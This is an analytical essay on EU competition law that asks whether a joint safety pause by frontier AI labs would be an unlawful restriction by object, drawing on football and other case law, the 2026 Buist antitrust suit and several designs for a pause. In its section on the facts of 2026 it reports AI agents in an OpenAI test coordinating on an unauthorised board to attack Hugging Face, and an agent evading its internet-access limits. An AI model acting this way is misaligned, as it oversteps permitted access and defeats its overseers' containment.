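These positions are consistent if a crisis is relevant because of its effect on the market and does not itself excuse an agreement. The pandemic changed how clubs competed by stopping matches, making the end of the season uncertain and creating a danger that rich clubs would distort the remaining contest. A break-in at several hospitals would change what people fear from AI, but the four labs could still sell models as before. The labs would have a stronger argument if the incident had disrupted competition between them, for instance because a government had suspended all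 their products and nobody knew which would return first.

An emergency pact comes closest to the clubs' case when it protects fair competition. If an attacker stole unreleased models from several labs, the labs might agree that for a few weeks none of them would release anything built with another's stolen work. That pact would reduce the number of products on sale, but it would also stop labs from winning customers with a rival's research. A general promise to wait until the public feels safer does not have a similar aim.

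Emiliou gave more weight to the emergency than the Court did. He thought the authorities' statement on cooperation might support the view that clubs could reasonably consider some cooperation necessary. Monti objects that a non-binding statement cannot relax the legal requirement of necessity. The Court relied instead on the fact that the clubs made their pact while the league was negotiating with the players' union, FIFA was proposing changes to contracts and registration dates, and the Portuguese government was adopting special rules for sport. The Portuguese judges saw the pact as one of a set of measures to restart the season. The Court also told them to check whether the league had supported the pact, though Monti says it did not explain why this matters. Labs that acted alongside public measures of this kind would have a stronger argument from context than labs that acted privately.

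The clubs' accepted aim of keeping squads stable did not cover every player who ended his contract early. Clifford Chance (2026) notes that the Court excluded players who left for a valid reason, such as unpaid wages. Labs that agreed to hold back every new model because of a risk found in one kind would have a similar problem, since their safety aim would explain only part of the restriction.

### Lack of experience and the narrow reading

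No authority has seen a safety pause harm customers, just as nobody had experience of a hiring pact in a pandemic before *Tondela*. The Court in that case began from what it knew of the general type, comparing no-poach agreements with agreements to share sources of supply, and then asked whether the circumstances made this one different. If a court began from agreements to limit supply, it would ask the same question about the labs' pause. After *Lundbeck*, novelty alone cannot keep their agreement out of the object category, but it would entitle them to a closer examination.

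How closely judges would examine the agreement's context depends on a distinction that the Court drew more sharply in *Tondela*. They may still examine context briefly for especially harmful cartels, as in *Toshiba*. For other conduct they must study it in more depth, and an authority must show that the agreement has a "manifest anticompetitive rationale". That requirement helps the labs, because a pause with a credible safety explanation might not have such a rationale. A lab would therefore argue that its agreement belongs to the second group. Its opponents would answer that a promise not to sell is a plain limit on supply.

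Monti thinks the division is a mistake. He would use a sliding scale, on which an authority must produce more evidence of context when it is less clear that the conduct harms welfare. This would suit the labs better than a fixed boundary, especially if they agreed only a narrow limit on one dangerous function. The Court has not adopted his proposal as a general rule, but it examined the clubs' pact at length even though the pact resembled a standard cartel, which points in that direction.

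The strict reading of the object category helps the labs less than they might expect. In *Tondela*, the Court applied it alongside the rule that an ordinary no-poach agreement is a restriction by object unless there are specific reasons to the contrary. Even when read strictly, the category includes agreements that plainly limit competition on something essential.

### Would the Wouters route reopen?

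If the labs did persuade a court to look at effects, they would still have to show with convincing arguments and evidence that they met the Wouters conditions. The Court widened the Wouters route slightly in *Tondela*, where it said the route covers any form of coordination between an association and its members. The Portuguese authority and the Commission had wanted to confine it to rules that an association adopts by formal decision. A pause that labs agreed with the support of a standards body might therefore qualify. It remains uncertain whether three labs that signed a contract with one another could use the route, since the Court was describing conduct that involves an association.

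Emiliou had proposed further conditions in his opinions of May 2025, which Monti's post summarises. Public authorities should have given the body its task or accepted its self-regulation, and EU law should consider the interest it protects worthy of protection. Safety would easily meet the second condition. Monti points out that Emiliou treated mere tolerance by the authorities as acceptance, which would make the first condition almost meaningless.

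The Court set a stricter test of necessity than Advocate General Emiliou had proposed. He would have given associations some discretion, so that judges would ask only whether the parties might have considered a less restrictive alternative. The Court required that no other equally effective measure would restrict competition less. It had allowed the Dutch Bar more latitude in 2002. The labs would therefore have to explain why separate testing, staged releases or restricted access could not have achieved the same safety without an agreement on timing.

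The labs would still benefit from having their agreement assessed by its effects. Monti expects that an authority would find it hard to prove anticompetitive effects once a court had accepted that an agreement had pro-competitive features. Many authorities might drop the case at that point.

### How far the argument goes

As the case law stands, a sincere safety purpose would probably not take an agreed release date out of the object category. The Court has said that legitimate aims are not decisive, that aims neutral towards competition do not count in the way the clubs' aim did, and that an emergency is not an exception. A judge who fully accepted the labs' account of their motives could still find a restriction by object and leave them to seek an exemption under Article 101(3).

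The argument becomes serious if the labs can prove that the safety problem they are addressing also harms competition. They might show that careless rivals free-ride on the trust that others build, or that an incident had distorted competition and a short standstill would restore it. The more closely the restriction is tailored to that problem, the more likely a judge is to ask for evidence of effects. The result is hard to predict for a limit on one dangerous function after a specific incident. To defend a general pause on all new models, the labs would need the Court to extend *Tondela* from football, where rivals need one another, to an industry where each company would gain from winning all the customers.

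## What do the facts of 2026 suggest about the purpose and context of a joint pause?

If the labs agreed on a pause, a court would assess its terms in light of the circumstances in which they signed it, including the risk they were responding to and how they had competed until then. The labs' motives would not decide whether the pause was a restriction by object, but judges may use them as evidence, and the events of 2026 provide such evidence for both sides.

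### The case for a safety purpose

The labs' best evidence is the July attack on Hugging Face. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 agents in an OpenAI test had exchanged messages on an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. Because an outside investigator documented harm to another company, an authority would find it harder than in the Avastin case to argue that the labs had exaggerated the risk.

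The incident supports some restrictions better than others. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit* notes that the models involved were unreleased. So a promise not to sell new models before a certain date would not have prevented the attack. Rules on how labs contain models during tests would address this danger directly, and a pause in training the most capable models might too. If the labs cited the Hugging Face incident to defend a release limit, a court could respond that the limit did not address the danger.

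The labs have also slowed down on their own, at some cost. OpenAI said in August that it had paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks and kept its largest planned run of that kind on hold until 28 August. In September, after an agent in training got round the limits on its internet access, the company said it would pause other training, testing and use of its most capable models wherever they could operate tools. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported on 28 September that OpenAI had shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, after the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. Anthropic paused some of its riskier training for several weeks in the summer, before its six-week delay to pretraining, the long first stage of training.

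Outsiders cannot easily tell how much revenue these decisions cost. A model that ignores the limits its owner sets is hard to sell to businesses, so OpenAI might have held back GPT-6.1 Astra for commercial reasons alone. But a company that cared only about sales would have had little reason to stop so much other work at the same time.

Amodei and Altman have also offered to let outside evaluators work inside their companies. Cartels usually avoid such scrutiny, so the offer counts a little in the labs' favour. But the offer would not protect a pact that restricted competition. The Irish beef processors acted on a report that their own government had helped to commission, and the Portuguese football clubs announced their hiring pact to the public. An evaluator who checks whether a lab keeps its safety promises also has no reason to ask how those promises affect customers.

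### Why one-sided pauses cut both ways

The pauses so far help the labs deny that they have an agreement. OpenAI and Anthropic each had their own reason to stop, and EU law lets a firm react to events as it sees fit. In its 1993 Wood Pulp judgment, the Court of Justice held that parallel conduct proves concertation only if concertation is the only plausible explanation. Separate incidents in each lab's own systems are another plausible explanation for two labs slowing down in the same autumn.

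Labs' own decisions to delay releases could also reduce how much a later agreement restricts competition. Suppose OpenAI had promised its rivals in October not to release GPT-6.1 Astra before December. It had already decided not to release the model in October, so customers might have lost little from the promise. They would have lost more if a rival with a finished model and no doubts about it had made the same promise. A court looking at context would have to ask what each lab would have done without the agreement.

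On the other hand, the pauses weaken the claim that labs can only slow down together. The lab employees who signed the July letter described "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" (quoted in Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, Associated Press). Yet two of the leading labs then slowed down unilaterally, more than once. The labs could answer that a company can afford to pause alone for only a few weeks, and that the risk calls for longer. That may be true, but to show it they would need evidence that they lost customers or revenue during the short pauses.

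A pause by one lab also leaves its rivals free to win its customers. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, two days after the incident that led OpenAI to stop its training. Customers who wanted a better model that week could still get one, as competition is meant to ensure. A joint standstill would have prevented that.

A lab that has already stopped has a commercial reason to want an agreement. Its own costs are the same whether or not its rivals stop, but it loses fewer customers if they do. OpenAI published its proposal for shared capability limits two months after it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. This timing doesn't prove a commercial motive, since a company whose own model has just misbehaved has good reason to want common limits. An authority would still look for internal documents from those two months.

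### The case for a commercial purpose

Broadband Breakfast's *Federal Trade Commission Chairman Sees AI Antitrust Risks Upstream* (2026) reports that in August, before the pause proposals, Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), described competition among developers of language models as "pretty ferocious". He pointed to near weekly releases by Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta, and thought the cost of building a competitive model was falling. Asked whether four or five major labs were enough, he declined to give a number. If a European court accepted his description, it would have to treat release timing as one of the main ways in which labs compete, and so as something a joint delay would directly restrict.

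The labs' plans to sell shares give them a possible commercial motive for a joint pause. Anthropic's planned offering could value the company at about $1.4 trillion, according to Tom's Guide's *A lawsuit could force OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to stop building*, and the Business Times reported in August that OpenAI was heading for an offering too. A joint pause would make it less likely that a rival's new model took a lab's customers just before the sale, and it would postpone the cost of the next round of training. But investors paying such prices expect growth, which a pause would slow. What the labs told their bankers would be better evidence of motive, and a presentation that described a pause as protecting profit margins would hurt their case much more than the offering itself.

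Competition from open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, gives the labs another reason to want a slower race, but it also makes a pause among a few of them risky. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 58 in late September on the index kept by Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models. Xiaomi, a Chinese electronics company, said its best open-weight model scored 46.3. The leading score had been 53 at the start of the month, so the gap may be months of progress, not years. If the closed labs stopped for 90 days and the open-weight developers did not, customers would have more reason to switch to a model that costs them little beyond the computing power to run it.

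An agreement to restrict supply is profitable only if outsiders cannot fill the gap. A voluntary pause among three or four American labs, while others remain free to continue, might lose them customers, which makes a purely commercial motive less plausible. A commercial motive becomes more plausible if the labs expect outsiders to be held back too, by law or by other means.

Tom's Hardware reports that Amodei's essay mentions a wish to slow China's progress and widen the American lead. Amodei presents this as a question of security, and a government might agree. But Chinese firms make several of the strongest open-weight models, so slowing China would also slow some of the labs' competitors. China Daily, a state newspaper, called the proposed arrangement a "club whose membership rules have been drafted before the guest list is announced". The newspaper has an obvious interest in saying so,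 but its objection resembles the Court's criticism of FIFA and UEFA for controlling rivals' access to their market without clear criteria.

The American labs' shared interest in Chinese competition also predates the summer. Semafor's *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant* (2026) mentions a Bloomberg report that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were working together in April against Chinese attempts to copy their models. Omeed Assefi, the acting head of the US Justice Department's antitrust division, said only that his staff monitored such matters. Preventing copying is a lawful aim, but an authority could cite the cooperation as evidence that the three companies shared a commercial concern about Chinese rivals before the Hugging Face attack.

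American officials have been the most direct in linking safety to protection from rivals. The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* reports that in mid-September Ferguson said his "alarm bells go off" when companies ask Washington for regulation and an antitrust exemption at the same time. He thought they were seeking barriers to entry that would protect them from challengers. He was giving a personal opinion and did not name Anthropic. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* attributes a similar charge to the Trump administration, after AI companies approached Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption for a coordinated slowdown. In business jargon, a moat is whatever keeps competitors away from an established firm.

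In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, had already accused Anthropic of a "regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", meaning that it wanted to frighten officials into writing rules that suited it. Aidan Gomez, co-founder of the Canadian AI company Cohere, wrote in September 2026 that commercially aligned companies should not write the rules "behind an antitrust waiver". Gomez competes with the labs and Sacks had long opposed the regulation that Anthropic wanted, so neither is neutral.

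Nearly all these critics are talking about lobbying, which the Commission's competition department did not challenge in the German carmakers' case. The criticism would matter more if the labs wrote a pause into the rules of a standards body and then asked governments or large customers to require compliance. Companies that had no part in setting the threshold would then have to meet it, and a court could treat their exclusion as part of the agreement's purpose.

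### Buist v. Anthropic

The commercial interpretation is already before an American court. On 18 September, four subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI (Musk's AI company, formerly called xAI) in the federal court for the Northern District of California. The plaintiffs are in Florida and California, according to Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'*, and they want to represent everyone in the United States who pays for one of the four services.

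The plaintiffs argue that the companies broke the Sherman Act by agreeing to slow down. Legal 500's *Demandados por querer ir más despacio (Video)* (2026), a column in Spanish, explains that they treat Amodei's essay of 12 September as the offer and his rivals' public replies that day as the acceptance. They trace the coordination back to the employees' letter in July. They allege that subscribers will get less for their money because the models will improve more slowly than they would have under competition.

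The plaintiffs argue that competitors may not "decide among themselves that competition is too dangerous", a phrase quoted in CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*. They accept that each company may slow down on its own, and they do not object to the labs lobbying for regulation or even for an antitrust exemption. Their lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, shares the labs' fear that AI could escape human control, but thinks that private agreements among profit-making companies make this more likely.

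Huamani's account of the complaint mentions no specific remedy. Federal antitrust law allows private plaintiffs to claim triple their losses and seek an injunction. An injunction against coordination would leave every lab free to pause alone, so it would fit what the plaintiffs say they want.

The weakest part of the case is the alleged agreement, since neither Musk nor Altman named a limit in his public reply. There is some evidence of private contact. The Indian Express reports that Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief lobbyist, said the company had been working with Anthropic and Google on safety for several weeks, but he did not mention any limit on development. Altman likewise spoke of giving the public confidence in OpenAI's models, which he said the company could start doing without waiting for an antitrust exemption or legislation. The plaintiffs will probably need internal messages that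 show what the labs promised one another about pace.

So far the court has dealt with who will be in the case, and it does not appear to have ruled on whether the complaint describes an unlawful agreement. SpaceXAI tried to separate itself from the other defendants and to rely on arbitration, which the plaintiffs opposed on 27 October (Koenig, 2026, *AI Users Say SpaceXAI Can't Split, Arbitrate Slowdown Suit*). By 16 November the judge had refused to let SpaceXAI separate itself (Mathur-Ashton, 2026, *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action*).

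European subscribers could bring a similar claim under Article 101, but they would have the same difficulty proving an agreement. EU law presumes that cartels cause harm unless the defendants show otherwise, but a subscriber would still have to put a value on improvements that never arrived, which is harder than calculating a price cartel's overcharge.

In November, other campaigners went to court for the opposite reason. Tom's Guide reports that four nonprofits, including Public Citizen, sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI in San Francisco under California's unfair competition law, asking a judge to stop the companies from developing or deploying new models. If the judge agreed, each lab would stop because of the order, not because of a promise to its rivals. A joint settlement would be riskier, as Lundbeck's agreements with generic companies showed.

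### Why American answers do not carry over

American commentary on these disputes uses the category of per se illegality, which resembles restriction by object but works differently. US judges treat some agreements between competitors, such as price fixing, as illegal per se and condemn them without hearing any justification. Axinn, a US law firm, explains "by object" as "per se" in a 2026 note on information exchange. Both categories remove the need to prove the agreement's effects on the market. But a per se finding settles whether the defendants broke the law, while labs whose pause was a restriction by object in the EU could still claim an exemption under Article 101(3). EU courts also examine the context and aims of the particular agreement before they classify it.

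The EU rule is sometimes stricter than the US one. For instance, the Commission usually treats a supplier's minimum resale price as a restriction by object, whereas the US Supreme Court has required a fuller analysis since 2007. A pause that fell outside the US per se rule would come under the rule of reason, which has no equivalent in Article 101(1).

According to Legal 500, the US law firm Vinson & Elkins considers joint safety tests and the sharing of threat information lawful under the rule of reason. Álvaro Bedoya, a former FTC commissioner, and Jonathan Kanter, a former head of antitrust at the Justice Department, agree that companies need no exemption to work together on safety. Vinson & Elkins regards the same rule as a fragile basis for a pact to slow innovation. A European lawyer would probably draw a similar line between safety cooperation and such a pact, but would base it on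 the object test.

Even in the United States, the government has given the labs no assurance about a slowdown. The Legal 500 column notes that the White House accord gave no immunity to the companies now facing the lawsuit. Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, told a hearing that "there is no world" in which he would agree to an exemption. On 17 September a senior US official said that enforcers needed to hear more about possible AI safety collaborations before deciding whether these were a problem, as Perlman (2026) reports for Law360.

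### What EU officials have said

There is less evidence from the EU. Perlman reports that Teresa Ribera, the European commissioner for competition, raised concerns on the same day about the need to regulate AI companies. Her concerns do not show how the Commission would classify a pause under Article 101, although they suggest that she does not think the industry should be left to govern itself.

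In March, six months before Amodei's proposal, she told a competition conference in Berlin that the Commission was looking at the whole AI supply chain, from applications and models to data, cloud services and energy, according to Reporter.gr's *Bloomberg*. She warned that companies could entrench their power in these markets. An authority with this concern would probably ask early on whether a pause helped the leading labs stay ahead.

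Commission President Ursula von der Leyen extended an invitation to the labs in her September address, but it does not appear to have led to published guidance on joint pauses. An invitation from a political leader does not authorise competitors to agree on output. But if officials set the agenda and the labs discussed only the safeguards that officials asked about, the labs could point to that context, much as the Portuguese clubs could point to the public measures taken around their pact.

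The EU appears to have no formal position on a joint pause, and the labs could not treat the Commission's silence as permission. In *Schenker* (2013), a case about Austrian freight forwarders, the Court of Justice held that a firm cannot escape a fine on the ground that a lawyer, or even a national competition authority, led it to believe its conduct was lawful.

Huijts, whose analysis under EU law is still the fullest, also examined whether EU legislation already deals with the danger. The AI Act requires providers of the most powerful models to evaluate them, run adversarial tests, reduce risks, report incidents and protect the models from theft or intrusion. But these duties generally do not cover internal testing, where the Hugging Face attack began. The Digital Services Act requires very large online platforms and search engines to assess the risks they create, but it too has limited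 application where the model is not part of the regulated service.

The gap in the legislation supports the labs' account of their purpose, because they would be dealing with a risk the legislature has not covered. It also weakens any claim that the law left them no choice.

Huijts concludes that carefully structured discussions of common safety standards may be possible if they do not impede market entry or expansion. The labs could meet this condition with rules for containing agents during tests, because a newcomer could adopt them without slowing down. The condition would be much harder to meet with a limit on capability or the pace of training, because such a limit prevents the labs that accept it from expanding and may also prevent entry if customers or governments later demand it of everyone.

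## Which designs of a joint pause are most and least likely to be restrictions by object?

Whether labs can meet Huijts's condition depends on how they design their cooperation. Designs range from a chief executive announcing a pause that applies only to her own company to four companies signing a contract that stops all of them from training anything new before 1 March. Most of what the labs have discussed lies between these, and changing a single term can move an agreement into or out of the category of restrictions by object.

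### Two earlier studies

Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed the best-known design in a 2023 paper on coordinated pausing. As Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, summarises it, the scheme has five steps:

1. Evaluators test frontier models for dangerous capabilities.
2. When a model fails, its developer stops training it, stops developing and deploying similar models, and publishes no related research.
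3. Other developers learn of the failure and do the same with their own similar models.
4. The developers analyse the capability and put safeguards in place.
5. Each developer resumes only when it reaches defined safety thresholds.

Competition law is mainly concerned with a lab pausing because another lab's model has failed. Alaga and Schuett describe four ways to arrange this. Labs might pause voluntarily under public pressure alone, sign a contract with one another, each sign a separate contract with the same auditor, or be required by law to pause. Under US law, Felstead sees little risk in voluntary pausing, considerable risk in a contract between labs, and a somewhat better case for the shared auditor.

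Hua and Belfield (2021), in *AI & Antitrust*, similarly assessed fourteen forms of cooperation under Article 101. Most, such as information exchange, standard-setting and mutual monitoring, are meant for the near term. The closest to a pause is the Assist Clause in OpenAI's 2018 charter, in which OpenAI promised to stop competing with, and start assisting, any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building artificial general intelligence before it did. Hua and Belfield concluded that the clause falls outside Article 101 if OpenAI really decided on it alone, and advised the company not to persuade rivals to adopt it. If rivals did agree to be bound, the agreement itself could break the law, even if none of them ever had to stop competing. Labs that sign an evaluation-triggered pause could therefore face a fine even if no model ever fails the test.

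Some of this analysis is out of date. Hua and Belfield mentioned Wouters as another possible way for an agreement to fall outside Article 101(1), but two years later the Court held in Super League that Wouters does not apply to restrictions by object. The Commission has also replaced the guidelines and the research exemption that Hua and Belfield relied on.

### Seven designs in order of risk

No court has ruled on any of these designs, so their order rests on analogy with earlier cases and on the Commission's guidance.

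| Design | What each lab gives up | Likely position under Article 101(1) |
|---|---|---|
| Parallel public pledges | Nothing it has promised to a rival | Outside the prohibition if each lab decides alone |
| Shared test method | Nothing, since each lab decides what to do about the result | Unlikely to restrict competition if labs keep their plans to themselves |
| Common safety standard open to all | Nothing if the standard is voluntary | Usually lawful if voluntary, uncertain if binding |
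| Separate contracts with one auditor | The freedom to continue when a rival's model fails | Serious risk of a restriction by object |
| Evaluation-triggered pause binding all | The same freedom, promised directly to rivals | Probably a restriction by object, though the terms could change this |
| Fixed compute cap | Larger training runs, whatever the tests show | Very likely a restriction by object if it covers all computing, uncertain if it covers only the size of training runs |
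| Fixed-date moratorium | All new training or releases until the date | Very likely a restriction by object |

The triggered pause and the compute cap are similarly likely to be restrictions by object. A cap applies all the time and isn't tied to a particular danger, but labs can keep training under it. A cap on the size of training runs might therefore be legally safer than a badly designed triggered pause. A fixed-date moratorium lacks both the link to a danger and the freedom to keep training. It stops even labs whose models have passed every test, and it ends on a set date whether or not anyone has solved the problem.

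### When an essay becomes a concerted practice

A court could find a concerted practice if a lab published an essay about slowing down that revealed the lab's plans, rivals accepted what it proposed, and their later conduct followed from it. Publishing the essay openly does not rule this out. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the applicability of Article 101* (2023) warn that competitors can use public announcements to signal their intentions or to find a point around which to coordinate.

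Suppose Lab A's chief executive writes to Lab B's that A will start no training run before January if B does the same. B's chief executive replies "Agreed", and neither lab starts a run that autumn. A has disclosed a strategic plan and made it conditional on B's conduct, and B has accepted. The labs' best defence would be evidence that each had its own reason to wait.

Amodei's September essay and the replies to it fall short of this because none of them sets a specific date or limit. The speed of the replies is weak evidence of coordination. Stronger evidence would be private messages showing that the companies had discussed the replies before the essay appeared, or training schedules that moved together afterward.

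The Commission advises firms not to announce strategic steps that depend on what their competitors do. In its example, three firms face rising costs, and one should not say publicly that the sector will stay profitable as long as the other two also pass the costs on. Felstead quotes Anthropic as saying that it expected to slow down if others verifiably did so. That statement is conditional in the same way, but it named no date or model, so it gave rivals little to act on. A more specific statement would be risky even before any rival responded.

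The Commission has some precedent for acting against public statements alone. Hua and Belfield cite its investigation into container shipping lines that had announced future price increases. The Commission's preliminary view was that the announcements broke Article 101(1), although it had no evidence of direct contact between the lines. It closed the case in 2016 after the lines offered commitments, so no court tested the theory.

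The safest pledge describes a decision that a lab has already taken about its own products, in terms that its customers can use. Anthropic's 14-day wait is close to this. OpenAI's plan to publish perplexity figures is harder to judge. For a model on sale, the figure may help customers compare products, but for a model in training it would mostly show rivals how far OpenAI had got. The European Commission warns that firms in a concentrated market may be implementing or monitoring a secret arrangement if they continually publish information, such as research costs, that has no apparent benefit to consumers. Labs that had agreed on a capability limit could use the published figures to check that everyone was respecting it.

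### Shared tests and common standards

Labs can agree on how to test a model without agreeing on what to do about the result. Felstead describes how OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on the other's public models in 2025. Neither had to delay anything, and because the models were already public, neither learned much about the other's plans. Felstead sees testing only public models as a possible shortcoming and would like labs to examine each other's models earlier. But testing an unreleased model would also show a lab what its rival planned to release.

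Under its rules on information exchange, the Commission generally does not regard safety matters, standards and non-confidential technical issues as commercially sensitive, but it does regard costs, capacity, production and plans to enter a market as potentially sensitive. Exchanging sensitive information is a restriction by object if it can remove uncertainty about the timing, extent and details of changes in rivals' conduct. So labs may share a method of probing a model for weaknesses, but not the month they expect to finish training.

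Labs can give sensitive material to an independent trustee, or to a "clean team" of employees with no commercial role, and share only aggregated findings. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, announced an information-sharing agreement in 2025. Felstead found few public details about how it works, so outsiders cannot tell whether it includes these protections.

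A common standard specifies what a safe model must do as well as how to test it. The European Commission accepts that a standard will generally not restrict competition if all affected competitors can take part in writing it, the procedure is transparent, nobody has to comply, and everyone can use it on fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory terms. The Commission does not presume that a standard is unlawful if it fails one of these conditions, but the participants must then assess its legality themselves.

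The condition that nobody has to comply is awkward for a safety standard, since a lab that wants to cut corners can ignore the standard. If members must comply, the Commission sees a much higher risk to competition and, in some circumstances, a restriction by object. It cites its decision on Philips's video recorders, in which manufacturers using the Philips system could make only recorders and cassettes that conformed to it and could not switch to another system. A binding safety standard for AI would be less restrictive if labs could meet it in different ways. The Commission also mentions a cartel that used standards to prevent or delay new technology that would have lowered prices.

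The rules for sustainability standards are more generous. A&O Shearman's *Revised EU rules on horizontal cooperation agreements* explains that participants may accept binding requirements if the process for setting the standard is open and transparent, outsiders need not comply, and participants remain free to exceed the requirements. AI safety is not an obvious fit, although the Commission defines sustainability broadly enough to include human rights and resilient infrastructure. Even under these rules, a standard that disguises a limit on output or innovation could be a restriction by object.

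Another part of the same guidance might help labs more. According to Simmons & Simmons' *What's in the new Horizontal BERs and Guidelines?*, sustainability agreements fall outside Article 101(1) if they do not affect price, quantity, quality, choice or innovation. Agreements about competitors' internal conduct are one example. By analogy, labs could probably agree to keep agents off the internet during tests if this did not noticeably slow their research.

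### One auditor for several labs

In the auditor version of Alaga and Schuett's scheme, each lab promises the same auditor that it will stop if its own model fails or if the auditor reports that another lab's model has failed. The labs sign nothing with one another. Felstead thinks an independent auditor and objective tests could help the labs argue for a fuller analysis under US law.

In the EU, the separate contracts would probably not help much. A lab would have little reason to stop when a rival's model failed unless it knew that its rivals had promised the same. The European Commission calls some arrangements in which competitors exchange information through a third party "hub-and-spoke", and warns that all the parties may be liable. The auditor's report would be sensitive, since three labs would learn from it that the fourth was likely to launch late.

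The labs could not easily defend the pause as a necessary part of the auditing programme either. The Commission would ask whether the programme would be impossible without the pause, not merely harder or less profitable.

The arrangement is much safer legally if each lab promises to stop only when its own model fails, and if the auditor tells the other labs nothing. No lab's output then depends on whether a rival's model fails. If the labs had agreed among themselves to hire the auditor on these terms, a court might still find a binding common standard.

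### Could a research agreement protect a pause?

Labs might try to include a pause in a joint research programme. Regulation 2023/1066, the EU's block exemption for research and development agreements, automatically exempts those that meet its conditions. Norton Rose Fulbright's *The new Horizontal Guidelines* gives its expiry date as 30 June 2035. The regulation covers research that firms carry out together or that one pays another to do, so an agreement merely to stop research does not qualify.

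Suppose instead that four labs fund an institute to develop safeguards, and promise not to train new models while it works. Competitors qualify for the exemption only if their combined share of the relevant market is no more than 25%, which four leading labs would probably exceed. The regulation also lists hardcore restrictions, any of which disqualifies the whole agreement. Two of them matter for a pause:

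- **Independent research.** The parties may not restrict one another's research in fields unconnected with the joint project. Once the project is over, they may not restrict research in the same field or a connected one either.
- **Output.** The parties may not limit output or sales, apart from some exceptions that mainly concern joint production and distribution.

Partners are allowed to promise not to duplicate the joint work while it lasts. The labs would argue that training models belongs to the same field as making them safe. Even if a court accepted this, a promise to hold back finished models would limit sales.

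An agreement that does not qualify for the exemption is not automatically unlawful. However, the European Commission considers that hardcore restrictions are generally restrictions by object. That view would guide the Commission's enforcement but would not bind the courts. Labs should keep a release limit out of a research contract, because including one could make the rest of the contract lose its exemption.

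The stage at which labs cooperate also matters. Working from the earlier guidelines, Hua and Belfield advise labs to start cooperating as early as possible, because research cooperation is more likely to restrict competition when the rivals could each have developed the product and are close to launching it. An agreement on a safeguard restricts competition less if labs make it before they start training than if they make it when their models are ready for release.

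### A hypothetical agreement between four labs

Suppose four leading labs ask an outside evaluator to test whether their new models can break into computer networks without human help. If the evaluator finds that any model can do this, none of the four will train its next model for 90 days. The labs can overrule the evaluator by majority vote. A lab that breaks the agreement pays €100 million to the other three. No other company may join.

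An agreement that makes labs B, C and D stop developing better models when lab A's model fails a test, even though their own models have passed, would probably be a restriction by object. The failure is a reason for A to stop, but it is a reason for the others to stop only if their next models are likely to have the same dangerous ability.

**The trigger** for a pause makes the most difference. Suppose a failure by A requires the other labs to run the same test on their own models, and each lab stops only if its own model fails. Labs that pass keep competing, and any lab that stops has its own reason to stop. This agreement looks like a binding safety standard, and an authority might have to examine its effects before finding a restriction.

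The labs' choice of threshold also matters. If the labs already know from internal results that every next-generation model will fail, the test only serves to start a moratorium. A vague trigger, such as "a model that raises serious concerns", would be worse, because the labs could use it whenever a pause suited them commercially. Felstead criticises the Assist Clause for similar vagueness, because OpenAI's charter does not make clear what counts as a safety-conscious project or when one is close to success.

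Cutting the pause from 90 days to 14 would probably not change its classification, as the beef and Portuguese football cases suggest. Tying the end of the pause to the safeguard would help more. If A fixes the problem on the tenth day, the other 80 days protect nobody, and an authority would question their purpose. The labs could avoid this by ending the pause when the evaluator confirms the fix, with 90 days as the maximum.

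A fixed-length pause also affects labs unequally. A lab that has just finished a training run can use the time to prepare its release, while one that is about to start loses the whole period. To make the pause fairer, the labs would have to compare their training schedules, which is the kind of information they should not share.

**Who decides** is a problem because a majority of the labs could uphold a failed test result when they wanted a break from competing and overrule it when they were about to launch. In the football and skating cases, the Court objected to organisations that held power over their rivals without clear criteria to limit it. The labs could meet that objection by abolishing the vote and publishing the evaluator's criteria. They would still have agreed to stop competing when a test failed, so this would help less than a narrower trigger.

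Having a public authority make the decision would help the labs only if the authority imposed a legal duty on them. If it merely encouraged them to agree, the prohibition would still apply, as the European Commission notes, citing a case about French beef.

**The penalty** affects the evidence more than the classification, because the labs would have an agreement even without it. The €100 million payment would be some evidence of how much the labs thought a breach was worth, and it would compensate rivals for sales they lost to a lab that kept competing. Paying the money into a safety fund instead would remove that compensation.

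**Open membership** makes a standard legally safer but a pause riskier. The Commission found that X/Open, a group of computer companies, restricted competition by keeping non-members from influencing its standards, even though the group later published them. The Commission now accepts that a small group may start the work to move quickly, as long as all competitors can take part at the major milestones. Norton Rose Fulbright describes the current rules as more flexible on this point.

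But each company that joins a pause leaves customers with one fewer alternative. If every serious developer joined the four labs, the standstill would be complete. The labs would do better to open the test to everyone and keep the duty to stop as narrow as possible. Keeping rivals out also carries a practical risk. Hua and Belfield point out that a competitor that has fallen behind might complain to the Commission, and could supply useful evidence if it had taken part in the early discussions.

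With all five changes, the labs would have a public test that anyone could use. Each would stop only if its own model failed it, and only until the evaluator confirmed a fix, with no votes or payments to rivals. The agreement would have a fair chance of not being a restriction by object, but it would no longer be a joint pause, because B, C and D could carry on while A waited.

### Why an effective pause is easier to prove

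The race that makes a joint pause attractive to the labs also gives each of them a reason to cheat. Each lab will therefore want a firm commitment from its rivals, prompt notice of failures, checks that nobody is training in secret, and consequences for cheating. Felstead points out that these features would also establish the existence and terms of a potentially anticompetitive agreement.

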